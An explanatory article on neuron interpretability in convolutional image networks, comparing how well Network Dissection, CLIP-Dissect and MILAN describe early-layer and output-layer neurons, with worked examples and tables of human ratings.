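# Why early-layer neurons in convolutional networks are harder to explain in words than output-layer neurons

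## Neurons, layers and explanations in words

A convolutional neural network is a type of image-recognition program. It passes a photograph through a series of layers, each of which processes the results of the previous one, and produces a score for every category it learned to recognise. The layers consist of neurons, small units that respond strongly to some images and weakly to others. Researchers have built automatic methods that describe what a single neuron responds to in a word, phrase or sentence. This is called a textual explanation, description or label. People want these explanations because a neuron that responds to the wrong thing can reveal a bias or a coming failure.

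The methods work better in some layers of a network than in others. By some tests, the descriptions get worse towards the input, where neurons respond to colours, edges and textures, but by other tests the first layer is among the easiest to describe. Understanding how both can be true requires knowing what a neuron computes and what a test of a description measures.

### From a photograph to activation maps

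ResNet18 is a convenient example because several studies of this question use it or a closely related network. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced the ResNet family in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* and trained it on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

The network takes in an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Its first layer, conv1, has 64 filters. Each filter is a set of 147 weights, arranged in a 7 by 7 grid for each of the colours red, green and blue. The network lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the corresponding weight and adds up the products. The sum is high where the patch resembles the pattern in the weights. The network then moves the filter two pixels along and repeats the calculation until it has covered the image. Finally, it rescales the sums and sets negative results to zero. The result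 is the filter's activation map, a grid of 112 by 112 numbers that shows where the pattern occurs and how strongly.

With 64 filters there are 64 maps, stacked like the red, green and blue parts of a colour photograph, and each map is one channel. The weights are the same at every position in a map, so the whole channel has one function. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) follows earlier work in using "neuron" for the whole channel rather than for each position in it. In that paper, a neuron's response to a whole photograph is the average of the values in its map.

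Later layers do the same with maps instead of pixels. A filter in the next group of layers is 3 by 3 and covers all 64 maps, so it can respond to combinations, such as a corner made of two edges. ResNet18 has four such groups (layer1 to layer4), with four convolutional layers in each. Every group after the first halves the width and height of the maps and doubles their number. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes this as the common pattern of such networks, which continues until an average-pooling step reduces each map to its mean. The output layer computes 1,000 scores, one per class, from the 512 means.

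| Part of ResNet18 | Neurons | Size of activation map | Receptive field (pixels across) |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 64 | 112 × 112 | 7 |
| layer1 | 64 | 56 × 56 | 43 |
| layer2 | 128 | 28 × 28 | 99 |
| layer3 | 256 | 14 × 14 | 211 |
| layer4 | 512 | 7 × 7 | 435 |
| average pooling | 512 | one number | whole image |
| output layer | 1,000 | one number | whole image |

The last column gives the receptive field, the width of the square of pixels that can affect one value in the map. It follows from a formula in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019):

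r = 1 + Σ (k − 1) · S

The sum runs over all layers up to the one in question, where k is the width of each layer's filter and S is the product of the step sizes of all the layers before it. For conv1 this gives 1 + 6 = 7. The pooling step that follows has a window of 3 and adds 2 × 2 = 4, because conv1 moves two pixels at a time. Each of the four filters in layer1 then adds 2 × 4 = 8, which brings the total to 43. By layer4 the square is wider than the image.

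These sizes are upper limits. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that influence has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over the square, so only a fraction of the square has a real effect. The two ends of the network still differ greatly. A conv1 neuron's response to a photograph is an average over 12,544 patches, each about a thousandth of the picture's area, while a person looking at the same photograph sees a whole object or scene, such as a zebra or a harbour.

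### Low-level and high-level features

A low-level feature is a local visual property, such as a colour, an edge at some angle, a spatial frequency (how finely light and dark alternate) or a texture. High-level features are things like objects, animals and scenes, which take a large part of the image to recognise.

Neuron 28 in conv1 of ResNet-152, a deeper network with the same first-layer design as ResNet18, is a low-level neuron. Oikarinen and Weng think it probably just detects stripes. Neuron 504 in the output layer of ResNet18, which Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) use as an illustration in *CoSy*, is a high-level neuron that responds to coffee mugs. A 7-pixel window is too small to distinguish a mug from a bowl, and stripes as such are irrelevant to the mug neuron.

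In one sense the stripe neuron is the better understood of the two, because its 147 weights and the rescaling specify exactly what it computes. For some neurons of this sort, a short formula called a Gabor filter closely approximates the computation. Any difficulty with early layers lies in describing their neurons in words.

### How methods look for words

Nearly every method starts with probing images, which a researcher runs through the network to see what activates a neuron. CLIP-Dissect, Oikarinen and Weng's method, can use any collection of images, with or without labels. The few images that activate the neuron most strongly are its top-activating images, and a person or a program then tries to say what they have in common. This is convenient, but Kopf and colleagues point out that these images show only the extreme end of the neuron's behaviour.

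CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained together on a large set of captioned pictures. Training moved each picture and its caption close together in a shared space and moved mismatched pairs apart, so the networks can be used to compute the similarity between any picture and any word. CLIP-Dissect computes this similarity for every probing image and every entry in a concept vocabulary, by default the 20,000 most common English words. It then labels each neuron with the word whose similarities across the probing images best match the neuron's responses.

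Text-to-image models generate pictures from a written prompt, so researchers can use them to test a description of a neuron without a human judge. If the description is "coffee mug", for example, they can generate fifty pictures of coffee mugs and compare the neuron's response to them with its response to control images, which are ordinary photographs of all kinds. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of model to search for a description. A language model proposes a concept, the image model generates pictures of it, and the neuron's response to those pictures is the measure of how well the concept fits.

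### The output layer has an answer key

Training pushed output-layer neuron 504 to give high scores to photographs from the class "coffee mug" and low scores to the rest. The correct label for each of the 1,000 output-layer neurons is therefore known in advance, so researchers can count how many a method labels correctly. When Oikarinen and Weng gave CLIP-Dissect the 1,000 ImageNet class names as its vocabulary, it picked the exact name for 95% of the output-layer neurons of ResNet-50.

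Nobody can make that count for a hidden neuron (one in any layer before the output), because training never assigned it a class. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) also doubt that many real neurons have a single correct text explanation. Some respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity, and others respond to graphical patterns that are not verbal.

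The answer key is imperfect. ResNet18 ranks a wrong class first for about 28% of ImageNet's validation photographs, so a class name describes what an output-layer neuron is meant to detect, but only roughly what it does detect. A bigger problem is that output-layer and conv1 neurons differ in more than depth. Only the output-layer neuron has a name, which is usually a noun for something people photograph, and CLIP and the image generators learned from captioned pictures, where such nouns are probably common. Any of these differences could produce a gap. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that final-layer neurons may differ systematically from hidden ones. Comparing conv1 with layer4 is cleaner, because neither has an answer key.

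### Three meanings of "harder to explain"

People may disagree about whether a label fits a neuron. Two raters judged whether CLIP-Dissect's labels for 500 hidden neurons matched each neuron's top-activating images, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no". They gave the same answer for 68.4% of the neurons. One answered "yes" and the other "no" for only 2.4%, so in most disagreements one rater answered "maybe".

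A method may also produce the wrong words. CLIP-Dissect labels neuron 16 in conv1 of ResNet-152 "underwater", but Oikarinen and Weng think the neuron responds to something closer to blue. Human annotators had made the same mistake, so agreement between people doesn't prove that a label is right.

Finally, even an accurate description may score badly in a test. Kopf and colleagues mention "white objects" as a description that a text-to-image model may fail to draw. If the images are poor, a neuron that detects white objects responds weakly to them, and the correct description gets a low score.

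Studies often use only one of these measures and report it as the quality of the explanations, but a layer can do well on one measure and poorly on another.

### What could cause the gap

Five causes are on the table, and more than one may be at work.

Early-layer neurons may be harder to explain because language lacks words for what they detect. English has "zebra" and "coffee mug", but no common word for a green-to-purple edge at 30 degrees. Kopf and colleagues suggest that low-level abstractions may be inherently difficult to describe in natural language. If that is the main cause, people should struggle to describe early layers about as much as automatic methods do, and a formula or a picture should succeed where a phrase fails. The permitted length of an explanation would also matter a lot, because "green-to-purple edge at 30 degrees" is good English but wouldn't appear in a list of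 single words.

The right word may also exist but be missing from the method's vocabulary. Zaigrajew and colleagues note that fixed vocabularies often lack the precise concept. The effect can be large even for neurons whose correct label is known. Oikarinen and Weng measured how close CLIP-Dissect's labels for ResNet-50's output-layer neurons came to the true class names, on a scale where an exact match scores 1. The average was 0.97 with the class names in the vocabulary, 0.53 with 20,000 common words, and 0.42 with 3,000 words. Part of that drop comes from differences in wording, since a good synonym also scores below 1.

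A larger vocabulary does not fix every wrong label, however. CLIP-Dissect labelled the stripe neuron "zebra" even though its vocabulary included "stripes", which it assigned to a neuron in layer1 of ResNet-50. The matching step made a correlated-object error, choosing an object that often shows the feature instead of the feature itself. Early layers seem especially prone to this error because their neurons respond to small patches of photographs, while the person or program choosing the word works from whole ones.

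The image generator may be at fault instead. It can affect only tests or searches that use generated pictures, so the gap should shrink or vanish when researchers test the same descriptions on real photographs. Kopf and colleagues partly defend their test by arguing that an explanation should be understandable to humans, so a description too abstract to draw may be a poor one. That argument is fair for a label like "similar patterns" but much less convincing for "white objects", which are easy to draw.

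The choice of explanation also depends on how explanations are scored. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds to pets, and six pictures showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If the score is the share of pictures fitting the label that activate the neuron, "dog" gets a perfect mark, as does the right answer, "pet". "Animal" gets a perfect mark if the score is instead the share of activating pictures that fit the label. Dividing the overlap between the activating pictures and those that fit the label by their union penalises both errors, giving "pet" a score of 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5. Tests with generated images tend to favour labels that are too narrow, because the control photographs may also contain the described concept but the test treats them as if they did not.

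This could matter a great deal for low-level features. The usual control set for ImageNet networks is the dataset's 50,000 validation photographs, only 50 of which belong to the class "coffee mug". Suppose half of the 50,000 contain the blue that some neuron detects, and activate it as strongly as generated blue pictures do. A generated picture would then always outrank a photograph without blue but outrank one with blue only half the time, so it would outrank a random control 75% of the time. The correct word "blue" could not score above 0.75, while "coffee mug" could score very close to 1 for its own neuron. Real cases should be milder, since a generator can fill the whole frame with blue and most photographs do not. But if scoring is the cause, the gap should change when researchers use a different measure with the same labels.

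The last possible reason is that the neuron has no simple function. CLIP-Dissect labels neuron 2 in conv1 of ResNet-152 "music", which seems wrong, and neither human annotators nor the captioning method MILAN found a clear concept for it. Oikarinen and Weng estimate that 20 to 30% of the neurons they studied have no simple explanation. But they set the cutoff using CLIP-Dissect's own similarity score, so a neuron with a clear function that CLIP handles badly would also count as unexplainable. To account for the gap, neurons without a simple function would also have to be more common in early layers than in late ones. If a neuron has no simple function, better vocabularies and better generators would not help much, and people shown example pictures instead of a label would also do badly at predicting what activates it.

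## Matching neurons to a labelled list of concepts in Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues at MIT (2017) introduced the first automatic method for labelling single neurons in *Network Dissection*. The method compares the part of a photograph where a neuron responds strongly with the outlines of known things, such as dogs, wheels and grass. If the two regions overlap enough, it labels the neuron with the name of that thing. An extended version published soon afterwards, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), breaks down human ratings of the labels by layer and type of concept.

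The Network Dissection results are dated, since they concern AlexNet, a 2012 network with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5), and use labels that later methods have improved on. But they are among the earliest layer-by-layer evidence about the gap between early and later neurons in how easily they can be described in words, and they predate the use of image generators to test descriptions.

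### The method step by step

The method needs images already labelled with concepts. Bau and colleagues merged five existing datasets into Broden (the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset), which has about 60,000 images and 1,197 concepts: objects, scenes, parts of objects, textures, materials and 11 colours. One pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Most objects, parts and materials have outlines accurate to the pixel, and software gave every pixel one of the 11 colour names, but scenes and textures have only a label for the whole image.

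The program runs every Broden image through the network and collects all the values in a neuron's activation maps. It then finds the level that only 0.5% of those values exceed. The maps are smaller than the pictures (55 by 55 values in AlexNet's conv1, 13 by 13 in conv5), so the program enlarges each map to the size of the annotations, blending neighbouring values to fill the gaps. The pixels above the 0.5% level form the neuron's mask, M. For each concept, the program compares M with the concept's own mask, L, by computing intersection over union (IoU):

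IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

The IoU is the overlap divided by the union, as in the pets example from Oikarinen and colleagues, but counted in pixels instead of whole pictures. The overlap and the union are each summed over all images that have a label of the same category as the concept. A neuron counts as a detector of a concept if the IoU is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, the one with the highest IoU becomes the neuron's label.

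Suppose there are two photographs of 100 pixels each. A neuron's mask covers 6 pixels in the first and 4 in the second, 10 in all. The "horse" outlines cover 20 and 10 pixels, and 8 of the neuron's 10 pixels fall inside them. The union is 10 + 30 − 8 = 32 pixels, so the IoU for "horse" is 8/32 = 0.25. If 90 pixels in the two photographs are brown, including all 10 of the neuron's, the IoU for "brown" is 10/90 ≈ 0.11. The neuron gets the label "horse" because that concept has the higher IoU.

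The label "horse" is correct if the neuron detects horses. But if the neuron detects a particular shade of brown that is common on horses, the same calculation mistakenly labels it with the correlated object instead of the color.

### Types of concept from conv1 to conv5

Zhou and colleagues counted the types of concept in a version of AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene. The counts cover the 882 neurons (out of 1,376) for which human raters had accepted a human-written description.

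| Type of concept | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| All types | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |

Colours and textures make up 96% of the total in conv1 and 78% in conv2. In conv3, object neurons already slightly outnumber colour and texture neurons combined. Parts, objects and scenes make up 61% of the total in conv4 and 78% in conv5.

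Later work found the same trend in other networks. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) replaced the human outlines with those of a segmentation model, a program that assigns each pixel to a concept, and raised the 0.5% level to 1%. In VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, the number of object classes with a matching neuron rose from 28 in the eleventh layer to 51 in the last. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that textures dominate the earlier layers of a ResNet-50 and higher-level concepts the later ones. The type of concept therefore changes with depth, but these counts do not measure how good the labels are.

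### What raters thought of the labels

To find out, the MIT group needed human descriptions to compare against. They used those collected for *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014), in which crowd workers looked at the image regions that activated each neuron most and described the common theme. The workers used their own words, such as "car", "blue" or "vertical lines", because the researchers feared a fixed list would bias them. Three people described each neuron and stated how confident they were. The researchers kept the most common description, or the most confident one if the three disagreed.

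Raters then judged whether each description was valid, and the neurons with valid descriptions are the "interpretable" ones counted above. In the final step, raters saw 15 images with the activating patches highlighted and voted yes or no on whether a given word or phrase described most of the patches. Human and automatic labels appeared in random order, and the raters did not know which were which.

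| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable neurons | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
| **Yes votes, human labels** | **82%** | **76%** | **83%** | **82%** | **91%** |
| Colour | 92% | 80% | 82% | 84% | 100% |
| Texture | 68% | 81% | 83% | 81% | 96% |
| Material | – | 50% | 100% | 78% | 100% |
| Part | – | – | 92% | 94% | 88% |
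| Object | 50% | 68% | 84% | 83% | 90% |
| Scene | – | 25% | 67% | 71% | 81% |
| **Yes votes, Network Dissection** | **37%** | **56%** | **54%** | **59%** | **71%** |
| Colour | 44% | 53% | 55% | 42% | 67% |
| Texture | 26% | 58% | 42% | 54% | 39% |
| Material | – | 50% | 50% | 89% | 75% |
| Part | – | – | 85% | 71% | 75% |
| Object | 0% | 59% | 57% | 65% | 75% |
| Scene | – | 50% | 53% | 29% | 86% |

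Zhou and colleagues conclude that people have no trouble identifying high-level detectors, while lower-level ones, "particularly textures", are harder to label. The figures for human labels support a narrower claim. Conv5 scores highest, but scores don't decline steadily towards the input. Conv1 and conv4 both score 82%, and conv2 scores lowest. In conv1, the human labels did very well on the colour neurons but worse on the texture neurons, scoring 68%, or 13 of 19. With so few neurons, the true rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 85%.

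However, these results understate the difficulty because they exclude neurons whose human descriptions raters had rejected. Raters rejected the descriptions of 41% of the neurons in conv1 and 51% in conv2, compared with 24% in conv5. If these count as failures, people successfully described about 49% of all neurons in conv1, 37% in conv2 and 69% in conv5. By this measure, the early layers are harder for people to describe, although some of the rejected neurons may have no simple function.

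The 2014 study by Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, shows no obvious disadvantage for early layers. Its workers named a theme for each neuron's 60 top images and marked the images that did not fit. In every layer, around 60% of neurons had a theme that fitted more than 75% of the images. This test is more lenient, because the same person chose the words and judged the fit.

The describers and raters looked at real photographs, so bad generated pictures cannot explain why people had trouble with conv1 textures in 2017. English may lack words for these textures, or people may struggle to see what the patches have in common, even if a good phrase for it exists, because a conv1 filter in AlexNet covers only 11 by 11 pixels. The study cannot separate these two explanations, because nobody gave the raters enlarged patches or a picture of the filter itself.

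### "Crosswalk" or "horizontal lines"

The algorithm labelled one conv4 neuron "crosswalk", while the human description was "horizontal lines". Zhou and colleagues present these as two descriptions of the same concept. The mismatch could also be a correlated-object error, since a crosswalk's parallel stripes often look horizontal in street photographs.

Broden makes this sort of error likely. Its texture labels include "lined" and "chequered" but none that specifies an angle. Broden also labels textures only in dedicated texture images, so the lines in a street photograph do not count as an example of "lined", although the crosswalk in the same photograph can be outlined and labelled. A neuron that responds to horizontal lines wherever they occur could therefore overlap well with "crosswalk" and less well with every other concept.

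The reverse happened with another conv4 neuron, for which people named an object, "windows", and the algorithm chose a pattern, "chequered". Only further tests could show which label was right in either case. Pictures of window blinds would help with the first neuron, because they should activate a detector of horizontal lines but not a crosswalk detector.

### How much of the gap comes from the list and the masks?

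For the automatic labels, the votes largely support the objection that these results reveal more about Broden than about language. In conv1, raters accepted 47 of the 57 human labels but only 21 of the 57 automatic labels for the same neurons. That gap is 45 percentage points, compared with 20 to 29 points in the other layers. Bau and colleagues also say that Broden's colours and textures match good interpretations for only a minority of conv1 neurons.

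The 36 colour neurons in conv1 are the clearest case, with 92% approval for human labels and 44% for automatic ones. The types in the table are Broden's categories, so they probably follow the automatic labels. If so, some of these "colour" neurons may actually detect edges. The method has only 11 colour names and assigns one to each pixel, so it cannot describe a boundary between two colours or the angle of that boundary.

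The scoring rule also makes colours hard to match. A neuron's mask covers about 0.5% of all pixels, while an average colour covers one eleventh (9.1%). Even if every pixel in the mask has the right colour, the IoU is only 0.5/9.1 = 0.055. A colour that covers more than 12.5% of pixels cannot reach the 0.04 cutoff. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises that cutoff as surprisingly low and unexplained. This criticism is reasonable for objects, but 0.04 is close to the highest IoU that an average colour can reach.

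Rarer concepts have no such ceiling. An object that covers 0.5% of the pixels in the same images scores higher than a perfectly matched average colour if slightly more than a tenth of the neuron's mask falls on it. This doesn't fully explain the problem in conv1, because colours still came first for 36 of the 57 neurons and raters rejected more than half of those labels. But it does make the mix of labels depend on an arbitrary setting. When Zhou and colleagues loosened the 0.5% level, more conv5 neurons got general labels such as colours and textures. One neuron labelled as paintings and another labelled as horses were both relabelled as brown. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, also found that changing the threshold favours some categories of label over others.

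Conv1 has much finer activation maps than conv5, so enlarging the maps should blur late neurons more than early ones. Coarse masks therefore don't readily explain why early neurons are harder to match to concepts. The problem is in the annotations, because a texture label covers the whole image even if the neuron responds to only part of it. Zhou and colleagues also warn that enlarged maps can be a few pixels out of place, which probably matters more for a thin edge than for a horse.

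Even with a better list, one neuron may be only part of a concept's representation. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) trained weighted combinations of AlexNet's neurons to pick out Broden concepts and compared them with the best single neuron. The combinations did better on average from conv1 onwards, and up to four times as well for some colours. If several neurons together detect red, "red" is an incomplete description of each. Bau and colleagues had defended studying single neurons by showing that randomly mixing those in conv5 cut the number of distinct concepts with a matching neuron by 80%. They ran that test only on conv5, so it gives little support for studying single neurons in conv1.

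The closed list cannot explain the human results, because the people who wrote the descriptions had no list. Some difficulty with early neurons remains without the list, though much less than the automatic labels suggest. Oikarinen and Weng later described Network Dissection as good at detecting low-level concepts and bad at detecting those missing from its dataset, and their own raters gave the highest scores to conv1, which complicates this conclusion. Their remark about Network Dissection is based on looking at example neurons, so it is weaker evidence than the 2017 votes.

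Researchers have since moved to free-form captions and larger vocabularies. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) had raters score labels for ResNet-50 neurons from 1 to 5. Network Dissection's labels averaged 3.14, and the paper's free-form descriptions averaged 4.15. The study left out conv1 and averaged the scores over the four later groups of layers, so the results don't show whether labels for early neurons improved the most.

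La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, came closer to testing the closed list. They kept the IoU approach but used a segmentation model that can outline any concept the user types in, so someone could add "horizontal lines" to the list. The model's outlines gave IoU scores similar to those from human outlines, but the experiments covered only the last convolutional layer.

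## Captions learned from human annotators in MILAN

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN, a program that writes its own descriptions of neurons instead of choosing from a closed list. It learns to imitate descriptions that people wrote for other neurons, and can produce phrases such as "horizontal lines" or "neon green". If the closed list was Network Dissection's main problem in early layers, MILAN should describe neurons there much better than Network Dissection did.

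### From human descriptions to a caption

For each neuron, the researchers took the 15 images that activated it most and highlighted the regions where its activation was in the top 1%. Crowd workers then summarised in one sentence everything they saw in the highlighted regions. They spent about 30 seconds on each neuron and earned 8 cents. Three people described each of 20,272 neurons, which gave about 60,000 descriptions. The neurons came from seven networks: two versions each of AlexNet, ResNet-152 and the image generator BigGAN, and one vision transformer, which is not a convolutional network.

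MILAN uses two models trained on these descriptions. A captioning model takes the highlighted regions and estimates how likely a person would be to describe them with a given phrase. Its input includes features from the first layer of another ResNet as well as later ones, so it has information about colours and edges. A language model with no access to the images estimates how likely people are to use the phrase for any neuron at all. MILAN combines the two estimates to score a description d of the regions E:

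score(d) = log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

This is weighted pointwise mutual information, and CLIP-Dissect uses a softened version of it. The second term raises the scores of rare phrases, and λ sets by how much. Without this term, MILAN would choose the phrase people are most likely to write, which often fits almost any neuron.

Suppose a neuron responds to plaid shirts and the models produce these invented probabilities:

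| Description | p(d given E) | p(d) | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 0.2 | Score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "similar patterns" | 0.020 | 0.010 | **−3.91** | −2.99 | 0.69 |
| "plaid shirts" | 0.015 | 0.0001 | −4.20 | **−2.36** | **5.01** |

"Similar patterns" is a slightly more likely caption for these regions, so MILAN chooses it if λ is 0. But people also write it for many other neurons, so MILAN chooses "plaid shirts" once the second term has enough weight.

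Hernandez and colleagues set λ to 0.2 because the full penalty discourages common words like "the" and tends to produce clumsy phrases. At 0.2, rarer phrases get a modest bonus. To be chosen over "similar patterns", a phrase 1,000 times rarer must still be at least about a quarter as likely for the regions in question, since 1,000 to the power of −0.2 is about 0.25.

That could be a problem for early layers. Few people would write "green-to-purple edges", even for a neuron that detects exactly those. If the phrase had a probability of 0.002 for the neuron's regions and 0.00001 overall, it would score −3.91, below "similar patterns" at −2.99. With λ = 1 it would score higher, at 5.30 compared with 0.69. It would also have to be among the 50 candidates that the captioning model generates, because MILAN applies the formula only to those. An early neuron could therefore get a vague caption even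 though a precise one exists in ordinary English.

### How far people agreed with one another, and with MILAN

Hernandez and colleagues used BERTScore to measure how closely different people's descriptions of the same neuron agreed. BERTScore uses a language model to compare the words of two texts by meaning, and identical texts score 1. The descriptions averaged only 0.17 to 0.27, depending on the network.

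Some of the disagreement is only about wording. For neuron 212 in conv4 of AlexNet, the three annotators wrote "the legs of animals", "legs of birds and animals" and "upper portion of animal legs". For neuron 290 in conv3, they wrote "whiskers of animals and flowers", "items with many thin lines in a row" and "lines radiating out from a common nucleus". The last caption describes a visual pattern well in plain English, but only one of the three annotators wrote it.

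MILAN's captions matched the human descriptions better than Network Dissection's labels did. The researchers trained MILAN on all but one of the networks and tested it on the remaining one. For the four AlexNet and ResNet-152 networks, MILAN scored 0.31 to 0.38 and Network Dissection scored 0.21 to 0.25. The second term, a bonus for rare phrases, helped, since the captioning model scored 0.27 to 0.34 without it.

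On all four networks, MILAN's captions matched the annotators' descriptions more closely than those descriptions matched one another. This doesn't mean that MILAN described the neurons better than people did, because a bland caption can be fairly close to three descriptions that are far from each other. Bai and colleagues compared several methods with the human descriptions of 103 neurons in ResNet-152 and found that even labelling every neuron "depictions" gave a better overall match than any of the methods. They concluded that the annotations are too noisy to serve as an answer key.

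Their comparison is still useful because it separates the layers. The figures below are average text similarities, as measured by the models CLIP and mpnet.

| | layer1 | layer2 | layer3 | layer4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CLIP** | | | | |
| Annotators with one another | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| MILAN with annotators | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| "Depictions" with annotators | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
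| **mpnet** | | | | |
| Annotators with one another | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| MILAN with annotators | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| "Depictions" with annotators | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both the annotators' agreement with each other and MILAN's match with them are lowest in layer1. By the mpnet measure, people agreed almost as well in layer1 as in layer4, while MILAN's match more than doubled from layer1 to layer4. This would suggest that early layers are harder for the captioner than for people. However, the evidence is weak because the measure scores "depictions" above every real description, and the sample has only about 26 neurons per layer and none from conv1. Bai and colleagues also chose only neurons for which at least two of the three descriptions were similar, which removed many of the cases where people disagreed.

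### Adjectives near the input, nouns further on

The human annotations are better evidence of how the kinds of words change with depth. Hernandez and colleagues counted the parts of speech in them for each layer. Adjectives roughly correspond to attributes ("red", "striped"), nouns to categories ("dog") and prepositions to relations ("above", "between").

| Share of all words | First layer | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
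|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Adjectives** | | | | | |
| AlexNet, objects | 24% | 19% | 16% | 12% | 10% |
| AlexNet, scenes | 27% | 26% | 25% | 20% | 18% |
| ResNet-152, objects | 12% | 11% | 13% | 11% | 9% |
| ResNet-152, scenes | 11% | 9% | 8% | 7% | 6% |
| **Nouns** | | | | | |
| AlexNet, objects | 38% | 38% | 41% | 43% | 46% |
| AlexNet, scenes | 38% | 38% | 40% | 44% | 46% |
| ResNet-152, objects | 44% | 43% | 44% | 50% | 48% |
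| ResNet-152, scenes | 47% | 46% | 46% | 48% | 46% |

("Objects" and "scenes" are what the networks learned to recognise. For ResNet-152, the five columns are conv1 and layer1 to layer4.)

The trend is clear in AlexNet but much weaker in ResNet-152, where even conv1 descriptions contain few adjectives. It is unclear why. BigGAN works in the opposite direction, turning random numbers into a picture, so its last layers are nearest the image. In the version trained on ImageNet, the share of adjectives rises from 8% in the first layer to 23% in the last. The trend therefore depends on how close a layer is to the image, not on whether it comes first.

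People also used a wider vocabulary for later layers. The raw word counts exaggerate this, since later layers usually have more neurons and therefore more descriptions. But conv2 and conv5 of the scene-trained AlexNet both have 256 neurons, and people used 297 different words for conv2 and 486 for conv5.

MILAN's own captions for ResNet18 show a similar pattern. Captions with adjectives are most common in early layers, captions with prepositions in the middle, and captions that combine very different things, such as "animals, vehicles, and vases", in late layers. Deleting the neurons with the most adjectives or prepositions in their captions reduced the network's accuracy faster than deleting random ones. Hernandez and colleagues take this as a sign that these neurons are especially important. Depth could explain part of the result for adjectives, because every later layer depends on the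 early ones. MILAN also uses adjectives about twice as often as people do (20% of words versus 9%), so its captions are a less reliable guide to the neurons than the human descriptions.

In *DeVil*, Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues (2023) found the same trend with a different method. Their program converts a layer's response to one photograph into a prompt, which a language model uses to write a sentence. For a ResNet-50 trained as part of CLIP, adjectives fell from 6.9% of words at layer 21 to 6.3% at layer 49, while verbs rose from 5.9% to 6.7%. The number of different words rose from 3,374 to 5,228. For one photograph, the word "zebra" fitted layer 49 best, "animal" fitted layer 39 best, and "pattern" fitted layer 21 best.

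The change in adjectives is tiny, and layer 21 is not an early layer like conv1 or layer1. The sentences also describe what a whole layer encodes about one picture, not what a neuron responds to across many pictures. The program learned from three million ordinary photo captions, which rarely mention edges or spatial frequencies. It may use fewer words for lower layers only because they provide less information about the objects that captions usually mention.

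### Where vague captions come from

Some captions for early neurons, such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", are a problem because they could apply to many neurons. The shift from nouns to adjectives does not in itself make early neurons harder to describe. "Neon green" is a good caption for neuron 223 in layer1 of ResNet-50, and "spots of the color white" is plausible for neuron 402 in layer2, which CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection labelled "dots" and "dotted".

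Some of the vague descriptions come from MILAN's captioner. Its captions average 2.7 words and use about 1,000 different words, while people's captions average 4.5 words and use 4,600. Hernandez and colleagues report that MILAN sometimes produces a phrase like "similar color patterns" for things absent from its training data. Kopf and colleagues note that its reliance on human annotations limits its use elsewhere, and in their test with generated images its captions scored close to chance.

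MILAN's captions can also be poor where good words certainly exist. On the output layer of ResNet-50, they had an average mpnet similarity of only 0.28 to the true class names, compared with 0.46 for Bai and colleagues' free-form method. In another test, Bai and colleagues chose the layer4 neuron whose caption was closest to the name of an unfamiliar category, such as those in the image collection CIFAR-10, and measured how well it picked out pictures of that category. Neurons chosen by MILAN's captions reached an AUC of 0.59, and those chosen by the newer method's descriptions reached 0.70. Bai and colleagues think MILAN scored lower because its captions are generic, so vagueness is not confined to early layers.

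On the five-point scale mentioned earlier, human raters gave MILAN's captions for ResNet-50 an average of 3.21, barely above the 3.14 for Network Dissection. For a ResNet18 trained on scenes, MILAN scored 3.14, below Network Dissection's 3.33. Replacing a closed list with free text isn't enough on its own. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to MILAN, though, because raters saw the images with the highest average activation, while MILAN works from those with the highest peak activation.

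A better captioner reduces the problem but may not remove it in early layers. Bai and colleagues' method captions each top-activating image separately, asks a language model what the captions have in common, and uses generated images to choose among five candidate descriptions. In a small test with 50 neurons per layer, raters scored its descriptions 3.54 in layer1, 4.00 in layer2, 4.24 in layer3 and 4.13 in layer4. Choosing with generated images improved the ratings in every layer except layer1. The researchers suggest that the layer1 candidates were too similar for the choice to matter, but the cause could also be an image generator that draws low-level features badly.

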